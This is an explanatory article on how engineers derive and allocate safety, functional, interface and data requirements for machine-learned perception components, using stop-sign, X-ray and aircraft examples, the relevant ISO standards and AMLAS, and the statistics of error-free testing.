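# Deriving requirements and metrics for learned components in safety-critical software, and showing that data requirements are met

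## What a learned component is and why its data must be assured

A learned component is a piece of software in which a trained model does the main job. The model is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training rather than from a programmer. The component also includes the ordinary code that prepares the model's input, for example by resizing a camera image, and converts its output into a form the rest of the system can use. Engineers now put such components into systems whose failure can injure or kill people. Cars use them to find pedestrians and road signs, screening tools use them to read X-rays, and railway companies want to use them to spot obstacles on the track.

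Most long-standing practices for safety-critical software rely on a written description of what the software should do. For a learned component, that description is incomplete. Much of the intended behaviour is defined by the training examples, so the component's safety case has to cover those examples as well as the code.

### How engineers argue that ordinary software is safe

The argument starts with a hazard, a condition of the whole system rather than the software alone that can lead to harm, such as a car entering a junction without stopping. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the consequences are, and decide what the system must do to keep the risk acceptable. Each of those decisions becomes a safety requirement, which they then assign to some part of the design. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of the car industry's main functional safety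 standard, ISO 26262, calls this step allocation.

An integrity level specifies how demanding the safety work on a part has to be. ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest. One input to the level is controllability, the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time, which is much greater with an alert driver than with nobody in the driver's seat. The level is not a measured failure rate. Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can quantify that, but software fails systematically, the same way every time the same conditions recur. For software, the level therefore mostly determines how rigorous development must be.

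Developers break each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code for it. They also record the links between requirements, code and tests in both directions, which is called traceability. An assessor can then start from a line of code and find the requirement it serves, or start from a requirement and find the test that covers it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, lists this cascade of requirements, with tests at every level, among the main principles of ISO 26262 for software.

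Verification is checking whether the developers built the software to its specification, and validation is checking whether it was the right software to build. Verification of ordinary code has some concrete measures, such as branch coverage, the percentage of a program's decision branches that the tests have executed. If the specification is good and every branch has run and behaved correctly, the assessor has learned a lot about the program.

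### What changes when the software learns

In supervised learning, developers collect pairs of inputs and correct answers, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). For an image task, x is a grid of pixel values and y is a label such as "stop sign". They assume that some unknown function f links inputs to answers, and they search for a function h that approximates it. They do this by adjusting the model's settings to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far h's answers are from the labels. But they want h to generalise, which means giving good answers on inputs outside the collection.

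Developers learn f from examples because nobody knows how to write it down. One high-definition video frame holds about 6.2 million values (1920 × 1080 pixels in three colours), and no engineer can state which combinations of them show a dirty, tilted stop sign at dusk. People can, however, label which of ten thousand pictures contain a stop sign, and those labelled pictures serve as that part of the specification.

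The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a learned component's specification as a set of training examples, which will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness: an input that lies between two training examples should get an answer that lies between their labels. Some learning methods do not reliably satisfy this assumption. The report also describes a system trained to tell bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background, a mistake the dataset could have permitted even if every label was correct.

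Training usually minimises the average loss over the whole dataset, which favours common cases at the expense of rare ones. If fog appears in 1% of the images, a model that fails on every foggy image and succeeds on all the others still has 99% accuracy.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) rejects treating the data as the whole specification in safety work. Some developers do this because it spares them from writing requirements for a task that is hard to specify. But accidents are rare, so a dataset covers them least, and developers still need concrete written requirements to build and test against. Also, if the examples were the entire specification, a mislabelled stop sign could never count as an error, since there would be nothing outside the dataset to compare it with.

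The older tools also work less well on learned components. The code that runs a typical neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions that are the same for every input, so testing it with a single image can bring branch coverage close to 100% while showing almost nothing about whether the component finds signs. No requirement can be traced to any particular one of the network's millions of settings. When a test exposes a fault in ordinary code, a programmer finds the faulty line, but when Hawkins and colleagues imagine a model that does badly in bright sunlight, their remedy is to collect more sunlit images.

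Even the word "failure" is difficult to apply here. ISO 26262 deals with systems that malfunction, but a sign detector can miss a sign in fog when its camera works and its code executes as written, because it does not detect signs well enough in fog. Delseny and colleagues explain that the working group revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 ran into this gap, which led to a separate document, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise when a function falls short of its purpose in some conditions without malfunctioning.

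### Operating conditions, inputs and the three datasets

No component is safe everywhere, so engineers first specify where it must work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to operate, such as only on motorways, in daylight and without snow. The input space is the set of inputs the component must handle, which engineers describe by both meaning (what is in the scene) and format (resolution, frame rate). The two are related, but fitting a different camera changes the input space without changing the ODD.

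An ODD limits the claim but does not make the world inside it predictable. The National Academies report notes that many such systems work in an open world, where new kinds of vehicle or object appear on roads well within the ODD. A system that uses a learned component to decide whether it is still inside its ODD will also sometimes get that wrong.

Developers and assessors need three separate datasets.

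- Development data serve to train the model and tune it.
- Internal test data let the developers compare candidate models on examples that played no part in creating them.
- Verification data are for an independent check, after the developers think that they have finished.

Hawkins and colleagues insist on hiding the verification data from the developers, because a developer who sees any single failing example can find a model that gets it right but may still fail on everything similar. The people who assemble the verification data also have a different aim, which is to find realistic ways to break the model, including awkward combinations of conditions that an ordinary collection would rarely contain.

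The word "validation" can cause confusion because safety engineers and machine-learning developers use it differently. Safety engineers use it to mean checking that a system or a requirement serves its purpose. In machine learning, "validation data" are the part of the development data that guides choices during training, such as when to stop. A safety engineer may therefore take a developer's good validation results, which are an early, in-house measurement, to mean that someone has shown the system to be fit for use. In AMLAS, validating data has another meaning, which is checking a dataset against its own requirements.

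### From hazard to test result

The reasoning that connects a hazard to a dataset has six links. An X-ray tool that screens for cancer, a source of several examples in Hawkins and colleagues, can illustrate them:

1. **Hazard.** A patient with cancer goes home undiagnosed.
2. **Allocated safety requirement.** The tool may miss no more than some tolerable share of cancers. How large a share depends on the rest of the system, and especially on whether a clinician checks the result independently.
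3. **Model safety requirement.** The model must reach a minimum true-positive rate (the share of real cancers it flags) and stay under a maximum false-positive rate, including on images rotated by up to 15 degrees.
4. **Data requirement.** The datasets must contain images across that range of rotation.
5. **Dataset evidence.** A count shows how many images there are at each angle, and a log records how the developers produced them.
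6. **Test result.** The model achieves certain rates on images it has never met.

Links two to four are translations, and each can lose something. The allocated requirement is about patients, the model safety requirement is about rates on images, and the data requirement is about the contents of a file store. A team can fully satisfy the fourth link and still have an unsafe tool if the third is wrong. Perhaps the main difficulty was the hospital's older X-ray machines rather than rotation.

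AMLAS, developed by a group at the University of York, organises the work along this chain. Its output is an assurance argument (or safety case), a structured set of claims, reasons and evidence that the component is acceptably safe in its setting. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the method, describes six stages. Stage 1 defines the scope and the safety requirements allocated to the component, without referring to machine learning. Stage 2 turns those into requirements on the model's performance and robustness. Stage 3 covers the data, stage 4 the training, and stage 5 the independent verification of the chosen model. In stage 6, engineers put the model into the real system and check that the original requirements still hold there. After a bad result in stage 5, the team may return to earlier stages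 to get more data or revisit the requirements.

AMLAS has two limits that also affect any work built on it. It takes the system's safety requirements as an input and explicitly assumes they are correct. It also focuses on supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, so a component that keeps learning in operation is outside its main scope.

### The main guidance and its status

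Besides AMLAS and the two car standards, two newer documents deal with artificial intelligence directly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by AI elements, whether through hardware errors, systematic errors or outputs that are not good enough. It concentrates on machine learning and has clauses on deriving safety requirements and on the dataset life cycle. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety and AI across industries.

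| Document | Date | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (malfunctions in road vehicles) | Second edition, 2018 | Current standard, revision under way |
| ISO 21448 (shortfalls of the intended function) | Full standard since 2022 | Published standard, earlier a publicly available specification |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 (AI in road vehicles) | First edition, December 2024 | Publicly available specification, a step below a full standard |
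| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 (functional safety and AI) | 2024 | Technical report, informative only |
| AMLAS | Guidance February 2021, journal version 2025 | University guidance, not a standard |

Several of these will change soon. Part 8 of the next edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, has reached the draft-standard stage. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the testing company UL, said the new edition would be released no earlier than 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the edition's topics. ISO/IEC's 22440 set of technical specifications has the same title as TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Voting on the committee draft of its third part closed in April 2026. Work on ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, a technical report closely relevant to model metrics, began only in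 June 2026.

### What a test run without errors supports

Nobody can check a learned component line by line, so much of the evidence about it comes from tests on samples. Assessing that evidence often involves calculating how high a model's true error rate could still be if it made no errors on n test samples.

If the true error rate is p and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n independent samples contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

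If a model makes no errors on 300 test samples, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 1%. A model with a true error rate of 1% would make no errors on such a test slightly less than one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. Supporting an error rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 samples with no errors. A single error in n samples raises the bound to roughly 4.7/n, so the team would need about 475 samples to support the same 1%.

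The formula is easy to misuse, mostly by counting samples as independent when they are not. Three hundred consecutive frames from a camera running at 30 frames a second cover only ten seconds and may well all show the same stop sign, so they are much closer to one independent sample than to 300. Likewise, thirty rotated copies of one X-ray are all data from one patient.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions the samples came from. If the 300 samples divide equally among ten kinds of weather, each kind has 30, and the bound for any one of them is about 10%. There is no bound for a kind of weather with no samples.

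Testing many models further weakens the evidence from an error-free test. Suppose twenty candidate models each have a true error rate of exactly 1%, and each is tested on 300 samples. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one model makes no errors is about 63%. If a team picks that model and reports an error rate "below 1%", the result mostly reflects how many models it tried. This is a good statistical reason to keep the verification data from the developers until they have settled on one model.

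## Allocating a safety requirement to a learned component

Allocation assigns safety requirements to parts of the design. A learned component may receive a whole requirement or only a share of one. For example, it might be required to miss no more than one stop sign in 200 under specified conditions. Hawkins and colleagues ask for requirements like this one, which do not mention machine learning or any model metric.

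System engineers can do much of this allocation before anyone trains a model. The numerical requirement they give the model's developers depends on things those developers do not control, such as the brakes, the map and whether a driver is watching the road.

### From a hazard to a failure budget

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an allocation for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards an area marked with a no-entry sign. The system raises an alert when a neural network detects the sign in images from a camera.

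Allocation starts with a hazard analysis. The alert can fail by staying off when there is a sign or by sounding when there is none. Pilots are supposed to look for the signs themselves, so the alert is only an extra layer of protection, and the analysis rates its failure as minor. Civil aviation guidance allows minor failures at an average rate of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour.

Engineers then divide that rate among the parts that could cause the failure. They use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of part failures that lead to the system failure, to add and multiply the probabilities. In Pai's example, missed signs are allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, a tenth of what the top-level limit allows over the assumed four-hour flight, and the rest is left for other causes, such as hardware faults. An aircraft meets two of these signs per flight on average, so the learned component may miss each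 sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The system has already received some credit for its pilots, because without them a missing alert would presumably count as worse than minor. The engineers therefore cannot count the pilots again when they divide up the rate. Hawkins and colleagues allow credit for human oversight, but they want it to reflect problems such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. They also allow credit for redundancy, so a learned component can have a looser requirement if an ordinary component does the same job in parallel. Pai's system has a single channel, which fails if any part of it fails, so its learned component gets no credit for redundancy.

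If no regulator sets a tolerable rate, engineers have to justify one. Hawkins and colleagues suggest starting from an existing system, published standards, or the views of experts and users. For missed stop signs, Paterson and colleagues propose a careful and competent human driver as the benchmark. Engineers then need to know how often such a driver misses a sign, which is hard to work out from accident records because most missed signs presumably do not end in a collision.

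Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that a learned component may be unable to meet its share of a safety requirement, for example because suitable training data are hard to find. The system engineers can then restrict the operating conditions, add a different kind of sensor or add redundancy, and allocate the requirement again.

Some requirements should not go to the model. The ACTIONS system detects wildfires from a satellite and sends out alerts. Its hazards include missing a fire and reporting one in the wrong place, and both depend heavily on the model. An alert also has to arrive in time to be useful, but that depends on when the satellite passes overhead, how soon it can send data to the ground and how the message reaches the fire service. The timeliness requirement therefore stayed with the wider system.

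### A budget for missed stop signs

Hawkins (2025) applies the same reasoning to a self-driving car that detects road signs with a camera. BSI, the British standards body, published the example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, in January 2025. Its values are illustrative.

The vehicle-level analysis produces a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of stop signs the car meets in 1,000 miles gives the permitted probability of missing any one of them. Hawkins gives no figure for either quantity, so suppose that the car may miss one sign per 1,000 miles and meets 200. The budget is then 1/200, or 0.5% per sign. (One miss per 1,000 miles would be alarming in a real driverless car, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

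The allowed miss rate depends strongly on the operational design domain. A car that stays in town and meets 1,000 stop signs over the same distance is allowed to miss only 0.1% of them, while one that drives mostly on motorways and meets 20 is allowed to miss 5%. If the manufacturer later extends the domain from motorways to towns, the detector can fail its allocation even though neither it nor the vehicle-level requirement has changed.

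Hawkins's car has several parallel sources of information, so the camera need not meet the car's budget for missed signs on its own. Suppose a map supplies 90% of the signs that the camera misses. The camera could then miss 5% of signs and the car would still miss only 0.5%. This works only if the map's gaps are independent of the camera's misses. A temporary stop sign at roadworks is unlikely to be on the map, and the camera may miss it because it is dirty, low or half hidden behind a van. If the map lacks half of the signs that the camera misses, the car misses 2.5% of signs, five times its budget.

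The same caution applies to using several learned components as backups for one another. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, propose using at least three that differ in their inputs, or in their models, training data and development teams. They think each component may still need development measures at the integrity level originally assigned, because they know of no accepted way to lower that level beyond the existing ISO 26262 rules for splitting it between parts.

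Another way to make the model's task easier is to reject some inputs before they reach it. In Hawkins's design, the pre-processing code can reject an image that is too dark or noisy, or that shows signs of camera damage, and the car can then move to a safe state. However, the car needs a safe response to every rejected image, even when it is travelling at 50 mph.

### Three requirements for the detector

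Hawkins derives three safety requirements, SR1 to SR3, for missed signs, false detections and position.

**SR1** requires the component to detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres. The requirement applies to frames because each sign appears in many of them. At 30 mph and 30 frames a second, the car receives about 179 frames over the last 80 metres. The system architect decides how many detections the car needs before it acts.

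The 80 metres should come from the car's maximum speed and worst-case braking. For example, a car that needs ten frames to confirm a sign and then brakes gently, at 3 m/s², can stop within 80 metres from about 47 mph. From 60 mph, braking alone would take 120 metres. So the distance in SR1 depends on an assumption about speed that the model's developers cannot see from the requirement.

SR1 is also closer to a model metric than to the technology-independent statement that Hawkins and colleagues ask for, because "frames" implies a camera. More importantly, they do not show how to derive 95% per frame from a budget per sign.

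**SR2.** Where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This wording is ambiguous. It could mean that the component must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of such frames, which limits false detections to less than 1%, or that the probability of a false detection must not exceed 99%, which would permit one in almost every frame. A developer might also take the 99% to be the model's own confidence score. Paterson and colleagues use the same example but state clearly that the probability of a false detection must be below 1% in each frame. Sentence templates for requirements can help prevent such ambiguity.

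Even under the sensible reading, a 1% rate is less strict than it looks. At 30 frames a second, it permits about 18 false detections in the 1,800 frames captured each minute, before any filtering. Hawkins warns that a car braking for a nonexistent sign may cause a rear-end collision, so something else has to remove nearly all of these false detections.

Suppose the car ignores a sign unless it appears in three consecutive frames. If the errors are independent, three in a row have a probability of one in a million, or about one false sign every nine hours. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign may cause false detections for as long as it is in view, and the filter would not remove them. Requiring more consecutive frames also delays the response to real signs.

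**SR3** requires the component to place a stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins gives the example of a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving a motorway. If the component puts it in the wrong place, a car on the main carriageway could brake abruptly. SR3 also gives a meaning to "correct location" in SR1, so a sign that is detected but placed 1.5 metres from its true position would presumably count as a miss. SR3 does not specify at what distance, or how often, the limit has to hold. At 80 metres, 1.2 metres is 1.5% of the range, which is demanding for a distance estimated from a single camera.

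Position errors can be dangerous in two ways. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which links perception errors to collisions, groups errors by whether they make a dangerous situation look safe or a safe one look dangerous. A sign placed too far ahead makes the car brake late, much as a missed sign would, while a sign placed on the wrong road acts like a false detection. An allocation may therefore need two limits for position errors rather than one. Lane centring would also need two, because drifting towards oncoming traffic is worse than drifting towards an empty shoulder.

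### Whether consecutive errors are independent

Whether 95% per frame is good enough depends mostly on how the missed frames cluster. Suppose the car stops in time unless the detector misses a sign in ten particular consecutive frames. If the detector misses 5% of frames independently, the probability of missing all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the errors are fully dependent, so that a sign missed once is missed every time, the probability is 5%.

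Even a little dependence removes most of the benefit. All three detectors below miss about 5% of frames:

| How the misses arise | Chance of ten misses in a row | Against a budget of 0.5% per sign |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in every frame | About 1 in 10 trillion | Far below |
| 1% of signs never detected, 4% of frames missed independently on the others | About 1% | Twice the budget |
| 5% of signs never detected, no misses on the others | 5% | Ten times the budget |

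A test that counts only frames cannot tell these detectors apart.

Pai's allocation depends on the same assumption. The aircraft system takes twelve images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. Pai models the twelve results as independent and permits the network a miss rate of 10% per image. At that rate, the system would overlook about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of its limit. If the twelve results were fully dependent, it would overlook one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai sets out to justify the independence assumption, which needs strong justification because it accounts for nearly all of the difference between the network's permitted miss rate and the system's limit.

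Real errors probably fall somewhere between independent and persistent from one frame to the next. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception in automated driving, contrasts two causes of an oncoming car appearing in the wrong place. It treats errors from rain or snow as independent between frames, but errors from the car's reflective surface as persistent, because the surface stays the same. But similar images do not always produce the same error. The University of York describes how a detector might rate an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one frame and 26% in the next, although the frames look the same to a person.

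The length of the gaps in detection can matter more than the overall detection rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested this in simulations of a car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further, and the length of the gaps had a much larger effect than the rate. A stop sign is a fixed object with a short approach, so the 75% figure does not apply to it, but the case for limiting the length of gaps probably does.

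If the 95% in SR1 applies to all frames pooled together, every detector in the table passes. But Paterson and colleagues write "any stop sign", which suggests that the 95% must hold for each sign separately. At 30 mph that allows at most eight missed frames out of 179, so even if all eight are consecutive, the gap lasts just over a quarter of a second. This reading would mostly solve the problem of dependence. However, no one can guarantee that a learned component will reach 95% on every sign, so the requirement would also have to state what share of signs may fall short, and that share should come from the budget per sign.

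*The missing link* proposes a more detailed solution for when developers can measure errors only in single frames. For each condition, such as rain, engineers list the patterns of single-frame errors that make up a dangerous sequence, then write an expression that bounds the probability of the sequence in terms of those patterns. They can assume that errors are independent from frame to frame in rain and that errors caused by reflective surfaces persist, but they have to defend each assumption separately.

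### The dispute over integrity levels

These allocations give a learned component a failure probability, as engineers would for a relay or a valve, although software integrity levels mostly set how rigorous development must be. Pai notes that aviation's guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software. A trained model is also deterministic once it stops learning, since it always gives the same answer for the same image.

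Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless argue that the model's statistical errors must count toward the limit on dangerous random failures. They work with IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, whose safety integrity levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. A SIL 1 system that acts on demand may fail on at most one demand in ten. In a simple example, they allocate half of that 0.1 to hardware and half to the learned algorithm. They then divide the algorithm's 0.05 equally between misclassification and the possibility that the developers misjudged the model's parameters because their sample was finite, with 0.025 for each. At SIL 4, where they put the limit at 0.0001, the same split would give the algorithm 0.00005.

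Pai responds to the point about determinism by arguing that the inputs vary unpredictably even if the model does not. The failure probability is then the long-run share of inputs on which the model is wrong. That seems right, but it means the probability depends on the model's surroundings as well as the model. If a detector misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 30% in fog, its overall miss rate is about 1.6% where 2% of the signs are in fog, and 6.8% where 20% are. A hardware failure rate also depends on conditions, but engineers usually understand how heat or vibration affects a valve much better than how an unfamiliar street affects a neural network.

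Morikawa and Matsubara believe that current functional safety standards do not allow safety requirements with probabilistic behaviour, or designs with an explicit probability of failing to meet a requirement. IEC 61508 also advises against artificial intelligence at SIL 2 and above, although Braband and Schäbe think this refers to systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault. Developers could try to rely on experience in service instead, but Braband and Schäbe put the failure-free operation needed for SIL 4 at 300 million hours, about 34,000 years for a single unit.

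The other option is to add a monitor, a simpler component that checks the learned one and blocks dangerous outputs. Braband and Schäbe accept this if the monitor has the required integrity level and checks every dangerous decision. Morikawa and Matsubara go further and conclude that, with a sufficiently independent monitor, developers can treat the learned component as not safety-related. In ISO 26262 its rating would be QM ("quality management"), meaning that no integrity level applies. The monitor must then meet the integrity level that the learned component would have had.

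Skoglund and colleagues add that the learned component keeps some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every type of failure the component can have. In their example, a network estimates the charge in an electric car's battery. A monitor can use voltage and temperature to block estimates that might lead to thermal runaway, in which the battery overheats uncontrollably, but the safety requirements for other failures stay with the network.

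A stop-sign detector is harder to monitor than a battery. A simple check could reject a "stop sign" in the middle of a motorway, but a missed sign produces no output to check. To catch a missed sign, the monitor would need either a map that includes the sign or its own sign detector, which would probably be another learned component. The monitor argument is therefore much stronger for false detections than for missed signs.

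In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (February 2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm dispute the common inference that a component rated QM cannot cause a hazard. They analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If its perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. Their ISO 26262 analysis rated unintended activation as QM because the driver remains responsible for the car, but their ISO 21448 analysis found a hazard that could cause severe injuries and that drivers could normally, but not always, control.

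The two results are compatible. An ISO 26262 rating combines severity and controllability with exposure, which is how often the situation arises. In the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, this combination of severity and controllability gives QM only if exposure is low or very low, and ASIL B if it is high. The rating also covers only malfunctions, and misjudging a road is not necessarily a malfunction. The example is an analysis rather than an accident, and the engineers assume the remaining risk is unacceptably high.

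The case for a monitor still holds if the monitor is independent and covers every dangerous failure, but their objection means that a QM rating cannot replace the analysis needed to show this. They propose a new requirement that the system use diverse sensing to confirm that the car is on a permitted road.

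## Writing safety, functional and interface requirements

To build a detector, a supplier needs an allocation such as "miss no more than one stop sign in 200", but also needs to know which camera produces the images, what the detector should return and how quickly. Engineers sort these demands into safety, functional and interface requirements.

A functional requirement states what the component computes. A safety requirement limits how often, how badly or for how long it may be wrong in ways that could lead to harm. An interface requirement fixes what the component receives and returns, including formats, units and timing. A single sentence can easily mix all three, as in this invented example:

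> The detector shall find 95% of stop signs in the front camera's 30-frame-per-second video and send their positions to the tracker within 100 milliseconds.

Engineers could split it like this:

- Functional: the component shall detect stop signs in camera images and estimate the position of each one.
- Safety: while a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres, the component shall miss it in no more than 5% of frames.
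- Interface: the component shall receive 30 colour frames a second, each of 1920 × 1080 pixels, from the front camera. Within 100 milliseconds of each exposure, it shall return a list of sign positions in metres from the front bumper.

Splitting the sentence makes engineers specify what it left out, such as whether the 95% applies to signs or to frames. The resulting requirements also need different evidence, because an ordinary software test can check the format of the list, but the safety requirement needs statistics from many approaches to signs.

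Safety, functional and interface requirements overlap. A detection that arrives a second late can be as dangerous as a missed one, so the 100-millisecond limit is also a safety requirement. Some functions, however, do not affect safety. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, give the example of a detector that draws a box round each object and names it. If only the box affects safety, developers need not apply the same rigour to the name.

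### What a car maker and its supplier have to tell each other

Car makers often buy learned components from suppliers and then struggle to check them. USCAR, the joint research organisation of Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, published a specification template for this purpose in March 2023. *DL-SPICE* (Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay, 2023) lists what the car maker and the supplier should each provide for a component based on a deep neural network.

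| Field | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Sensor and mounting | Image type, resolution, frame rate, lens, field of view, position on the car, calibration |
| Preprocessing | Every operation on the raw image before it reaches the model |
| Inputs and outputs | Data types, dimensions and ranges, the task, any confidence scores |
| Input assumptions | Expected size, colour, type and shape of the objects |
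| Noise factors | Sun flare, shadow, foliage, rain, snow, and their measured effect on the output |
| Latency and computing | Maximum delay, minimum throughput, memory and energy use |
| Degraded sensor | Behaviour with dust, glare or a blocked lens, or a statement that nothing mitigates these |

Li and colleagues also want examples likely to fool the component, such as plastic bags filled with air and banners with pictures of people.

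The template's entries have to be consistent with each other as well as complete. In one of its examples, a camera on the windscreen detects vehicles up to 100 metres away "under all weather conditions", and motion blur "shall be less than 20 pixels". With a lens that covers 60 degrees and an image 1,280 pixels wide, a car 1.8 metres across takes up about 20 pixels at 100 metres. Blur just under the limit could therefore be about as wide as the car itself in the image.

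The same example requires a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 decibels. This measure compares an image with a clean copy of itself. Developers have the clean copy when they add artificial noise to good images, but a car on the road does not, so it cannot directly check whether its images meet this requirement.

The template also divides the testing between the maker and the supplier. The maker may provide sample inputs with the expected outputs. The supplier reports results against the maker's targets and shares any other data it used. The supplier then repeats the tests on the code that will run in the car, because compressing a model to fit a smaller processor can change its behaviour. Both sides test the complete driving feature, and after release the maker watches for failures and new edge cases.

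Li and colleagues deliberately kept the guidelines light. The template has a place for target values and for suppliers' explanations of how they derived them, but it gives no method for deriving them from a hazard.

### What later standards added

Li and colleagues wrote DL-SPICE because they found Automotive SPICE, a model for assessing how well suppliers develop software, inadequate for learned components. Later the same year, the German car industry association's quality management centre (VDA QMC) published version 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, *Automotive SPICE PAM v40* (2023), which filled part of that gap. It has four machine-learning processes, MLE.1 to MLE.4, and one for managing data.

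In MLE.1, the team writes functional requirements, non-functional requirements such as robustness, and data requirements. It checks that they are correct, feasible and testable, and links them to the software requirements and architecture. VDA QMC warns that linked items are not necessarily consistent. MLE.2 covers the component's design, including its interfaces, and MLE.3 covers training. MLE.4 requires tests of both the trained model and the version that goes into the car.

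A team that followed the numbering strictly could write its data requirements before settling the image format. Automotive SPICE does not prescribe an order of work, so the team can settle the interface first.

VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE® Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026), an April 2026 preview of version 4.1, drops the separate practice of setting objectives for resource consumption and mentions resource consumption only as an example of what to analyse in the design. VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Guideline* (2026) describes version 4.1 as published. Engineers should now probably write any memory or computing-time limit that matters to safety as an explicit requirement, since an assessor may no longer look for it separately.

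Automotive SPICE rates a company's processes, so a supplier with a good rating can still deliver a poor detector. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses safety more directly. According to Hawkins, each refined safety requirement must trace either to its origin, such as an allocated requirement or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of inadequate performance. If the component meets a requirement in only part of its input space, its developers must report this to the system engineers.

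*AI-FSM* (2024), from the EU-funded research project SAFEXPLAIN, is an annex for companies to use alongside their ordinary functional safety management. It starts from the V-model, which pairs each level of design with a level of testing, and adds phases for AI. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, a SAFEXPLAIN lifecycle covers training and validation data, the training process and the model's use in operation.

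### Why an ordinary sentence pattern falls short

A common sentence template for requirements is EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which typically gives a condition and then the response that the system "shall" produce. For the stop-sign detector, an EARS requirement might be:

> When a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres, the sign detector shall report its position to the object tracker.

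Read strictly, this requires a correct report in every frame, which no learned component can guarantee. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar problem with a lane detector for a car that steers itself along the middle of a highway lane. The paper's EARS version of the requirement is that the component must output "the detected lane positions" whenever markings are visible. A detector that finds only half the markings could comply, because it outputs the ones it has detected.

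A longer pattern proposed for learned components extends an existing template called FRET. The table applies the pattern's syntax to the stop-sign detector, with illustrative values.

| Element | Meaning | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Part of the ODD where the requirement applies | Dry town roads in daylight |
| Condition | When it applies | A stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres |
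| Metric | Measurable quantity tied to the output | Longest run of frames without a correct detection |
| Acceptance criterion | Limit on the metric | At most nine frames |
| Number of inputs | Window over which to evaluate the metric | All frames from one approach |
| Failure probability | How often the component may break the limit | At most 0.5% of approaches |
| Confidence | Certainty required | 95% |

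As a sentence, it reads:

> On dry town roads in daylight, while a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres, the longest run of frames without a correct detection SHALL be at most nine, with a failure probability of at most 0.5% per approach, at 95% confidence.

This version permits isolated misses but limits the long gaps that would prevent the car from braking in time. It also lets the team calculate the size of the test, which is about 600 independent approaches without a failure to support the 0.5% limit at 95% confidence. The team must record whole approaches, because single photographs cannot show how long a gap lasts.

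Pai expects aviation regulators to require numerical safety targets for learned components, so requirements in that field may soon have to include a failure probability. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe the confidence element both as how much of the time the condition must hold and as uncertainty about the requirement, and they leave the details to later work. The table uses the ordinary statistical meaning of confidence.

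A limit given in frames also needs a frame rate. In the lane-keeping example, the error in the car's estimated sideways position may exceed 0.66 metres for at most 143 consecutive frames. Other limits in the case study imply 100 frames a second, so 143 frames last about 1.4 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres. At 30 frames a second, they would last 4.8 seconds and the car would travel 148 metres. The safety requirement therefore depends on the interface requirement for frame rate, and anyone who changes the camera has to revise both.

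A single requirement rarely covers every dangerous error. Shahbeigi and colleagues write separate requirements for position errors, false markings, missed markings and long runs without a detection. They consider a false marking more dangerous if it is closer than the real one than if it is further away.

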